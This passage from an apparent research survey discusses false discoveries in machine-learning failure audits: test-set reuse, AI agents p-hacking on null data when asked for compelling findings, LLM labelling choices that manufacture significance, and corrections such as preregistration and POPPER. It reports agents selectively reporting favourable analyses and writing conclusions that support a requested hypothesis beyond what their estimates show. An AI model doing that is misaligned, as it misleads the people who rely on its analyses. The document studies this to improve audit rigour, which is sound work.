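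*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) looked at entrants' own validation data in six competitions and again found no substantial overfitting. It suggests that entrants could tell from the public scores when their validation results were too good. Later evidence is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which studied automated searches for the best training settings, found that over-searching did some harm in about 40% of runs.

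### Why the damage was small

One reason is that test sets in machine learning are large, usually with at least 10,000 examples, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes. Suppose a model is wrong half the time and an analyst tries 1,000 independent, useless descriptors, each of which applies to half the examples. The largest lift will be around 3 percentage points with 10,000 examples and around 40 with 60 examples.

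*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a second reason, which is that the models being compared are similar. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, one will be right and the other wrong on 18% of the test set. If one is a variation of the other, this might happen on only 5%. Luck can create a gap between their scores only on these examples, so on a test set of 10,000, the typical gap due to luck would fall from about 0.4 percentage points to 0.2.

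*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites a theoretical result by Feldman and colleagues that reusing a test set does less harm when there are many classes. An entrant who learns that a yes/no answer is wrong knows the right one, while an entrant who rules out one of 1,000 possible answers still has 999 to choose from.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading AI agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero. The agents could write and run their own analyses, and were asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a valid test at the 5% level would do so 5% of the time. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

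The prompt pushed the agents to find something, so these rates may not apply to a neutral request. But an auditor who asks an agent to find where a model fails makes a similar demand.

Agents that tried to be careful did not always succeed. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents corrected for the number of tests, but which tests they included in the correction depended on the data. Models also behaved differently on data from a well-known study of the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable.

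Even a mild preference for good results can nearly double the false positive rate. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports a particular analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value. Among the reports of that analysis, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive 9.75% of the time.

They propose a correction based on rerunning the agent from a fresh start:

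1. Run the reported analysis on many random subsamples of the data. Separate the subsamples where its p-value is at least as low as the original *p* from the rest.
2. Give fresh copies of the agent the original prompt and subsamples of both kinds.
3. Record how often the agent chooses the same analysis on the favourable subsamples (*a*) and on the others (*b*).
4. Calculate the corrected p-value, pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

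If the original p-value is 0.03 and the agent chooses the same analysis on 80% of the favourable subsamples but only 20% of the others, the corrected p-value is 0.024/(0.024 + 0.194), or 0.11. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to about 5%.

The proof requires subsamples that are large but still a small fraction of the data, which is impossible with 55 questions. It also requires the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often, but an agent asked an open-ended question about failures may write a different descriptor each time. Finally, the prompt must not depend on the data, so the method doesn't cover an auditor who reads the results and then rewrites the prompt.

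Instructions can also change an agent's summary more than its numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Claude Code received a prompt to select findings that supported a hypothesis. Its estimates barely changed, but its written conclusions almost always supported the hypothesis.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) asked one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in a health survey, and another to find none. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. But the second agent's confidence interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the results are compatible. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small association.

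Analysts can also disagree when no one has asked for a particular result. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a study in which 73 human teams tested one hypothesis about social policy on the same data and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents also produced many different, defensible analyses of one question. An auditor who can see all the results therefore has many to choose from.

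### Changing the labels

An auditor can search by changing how a language model labels the examples, while keeping the hypothesis and the statistical test the same. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models and five to seven prompts per task. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared the results with those of the same tests on human labels.

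In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a false positive was possible for 69.7% of the null hypotheses.

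Choosing one combination without looking at the results was also risky. GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, gave a false positive for 26% of the null hypotheses and missed 32% of the real differences. Random labels gave false positives only 8% of the time. Random labelling mistakes mostly hide real differences, but a model that consistently misreads one group's texts creates a false difference, and adding more texts makes it look more certain.

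These figures treat the human labels as the truth. A test on human labels can miss a real difference, so some of the "false positives" may be correct. The models are also old, and larger models did modestly better. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell from 37% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 32% with the 70-billion-parameter one.

This problem also arises in failure audits that use tools such as SemSlicer. Each rewording of "needs several lookups" can produce different labels and so a different lift. If an auditor tries five wordings and keeps the best, a correction for 41 descriptors does not account for the four discarded wordings. The labelling model may also be more likely to mark a question as needing several lookups when it misinterprets the question. If the audited model misinterprets the same questions, the descriptor can pass a permutation test for reasons unrelated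 to lookups.

### Waiting for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to their prompts, settings and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. Researchers can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they commit. In the paper's sample of releases, the average wait was about two weeks.

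The test used 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks with no real effect. One task was to identify AI-written peer reviews among 100 from 2020, presumably all written by humans. The other was to decide which of two consecutive days of eating had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days. A combination counted as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

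| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Expected if results on successive models were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | about 88% |
| Calories | 44 | 32 (73%) | about 75% |

The last column comes from the share of all published results that reached the threshold. On the calorie task, hacks failed about as often as they would have if each had been due to luck. With 100 coin flips, 53 or more heads come up about 31% of the time, so the threshold is easy to reach by chance. Only two of the 184 valid results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for a one-sided 5% test. The calorie results therefore show that a new measurement removes lucky results, but they provide little evidence about prompts that really bias a model. On the review task, more hacks carried over than expected by chance, which suggests that some biases persist between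 models.

Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. Of seven hacks on the last model before the registration, six failed on the first model after it. Most of these were calorie results, so the same caution applies.

An auditor could use this protocol for the model that labels descriptors. Using it for the audited model would change what is being tested, because a new model makes its own mistakes.

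### Running a single test correctly

An agent can go wrong even when it has only one hypothesis to test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduced P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives an agent a question and a dataset. The agent must choose a method, calculate a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

The stricter of two scores requires the right decision and a p-value close to the one from an expert-checked reference analysis. If the reference p-value is just under 0.05, the agent's must be between about 0.014 and 0.05. Fisher-R1 is a small model that the researchers trained on simulated tasks with known answers.

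| Model | Right decision, easy / hard tasks | Right decision and close p-value, easy / hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% / 58% | 65% / 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71% / 47% | 54% / 26% |
| Fisher-R1 (14 billion parameters) | 87% / 66% | 64% / 33% |

In one task, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but still used a linear regression, and those values made the result highly significant. A rank-based test showed no association. The hard tasks also include groups of related observations. Auditors face the same problem when several questions share a document.

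The stricter score probably understates the agents' ability, because another defensible method can give a different p-value. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may also do better. P-Bench doesn't cover multiple testing, so a high score would not show that an agent can search safely.

### Choosing tests without seeing the data

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, let agents keep testing but limited what the agent proposing the tests could see. In their system, POPPER, this agent receives a broad hypothesis and proposes a specific test of it. It sees the data columns' names and descriptions and the p-values of earlier tests, but not the data itself. Another language model checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent runs it.

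POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, the measure of evidence used in betting tests, and multiplies the e-values together. With a false-positive limit of 10%, it accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10. In a published example testing whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of an immune protein, the e-values match the formula 0.5/√p. The first test had a p-value of 1, so the product fell to 0.5. The second, with a p-value of 0.0088, raised it to 2.67. The third failed to produce a p-value, and the published figures imply that this halved the product. The fourth, with a p-value of 0.00047, raised it to about 31, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

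Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of real datasets to measure false positives. They used DiscoveryBench, a collection of published findings from six fields, and two sets of hypotheses about genes.

| Version | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, two gene sets |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.3% | 8.2%, 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0%, 30.0% |
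| With Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4%, 17.3% |
| With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 | 23.0% | 78.0% on one set |

The full system's three rates stayed close to the 10% limit. The paper describes all three as below 10%, but the first is slightly above it, by an amount that could easily be chance. POPPER confirmed 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that the researchers treated as true. On one gene set, its results did not differ significantly from those of nine human experts, though the comparison was small. It worked almost ten times as fast as they did.

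The guarantee depends on three assumptions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every specific test must also be true. Each e-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen, so they cannot choose a test after looking at the data it will use. The decision to stop must depend only on results so far.

The results without the relevance check show how much the first assumption matters. The second assumption is only partly justified. The agent that proposes a test doesn't see the data, but the agent that runs it inspects the data before choosing a statistical method. Two tests may also use the same table, and a language model may have read published results from these public datasets during training. Shuffling the columns cannot reveal the effect of this knowledge, because it removes the published patterns.

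An auditor could copy this arrangement by letting an agent propose descriptors from a benchmark's format and subjects, without showing it which answers were wrong. But many auditors get their ideas from reading wrong answers, so the agent would miss some useful explanations.

### How failure audits compare

No published study seems to have directly measured how many false explanations people or AI agents end up believing as they revise explanations of the same model errors, although related work is scattered across several fields. It would be straightforward to run this experiment with agents by giving them real questions with shuffled error marks, letting them revise their explanations for several rounds, and testing the final explanations on separate questions.

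The study by Johnson and colleagues comes closest, but its participants never revised their hypotheses. One participant wanted to retrieve more images to check a hypothesis, and the researchers suggest tools that let people test and refine them in real time. Such tools could catch many mistakes, but if every check uses the same pool of images, they would also give users the feedback that makes a holdout set unreliable.

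Failure audits lack most of what protected the reused benchmarks. The LongBench v2 audit had only 55 questions for discovery and 60 for checking. The outcome is only right or wrong, and an auditor usually sees it for every question, while a Kaggle entrant sees only an overall score. Successive descriptors need not resemble one another as successive models do, so each new one can be a nearly independent chance to match the failures by luck. Training another image classifier also takes time and computing power, but an agent can write and label hundreds of descriptors with very little of either.

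A search is less likely to turn up a large effect by chance. The long-chain pattern in the linked-table audit, a difference of 57.5 points across 160 questions, would be hard to find by luck even in a long search. But a short search can easily produce a 15-point difference by chance in an audit the size of LongBench v2.

Many audits also use one frozen set of answers. Kaggle withholds its private data until the end, but an auditor who has already read every answer has no held-out data. The auditor can often avoid this by running the model on new questions, if the model is still available. But for long documents that need expert questions, new data may cost more than the rest of the audit.
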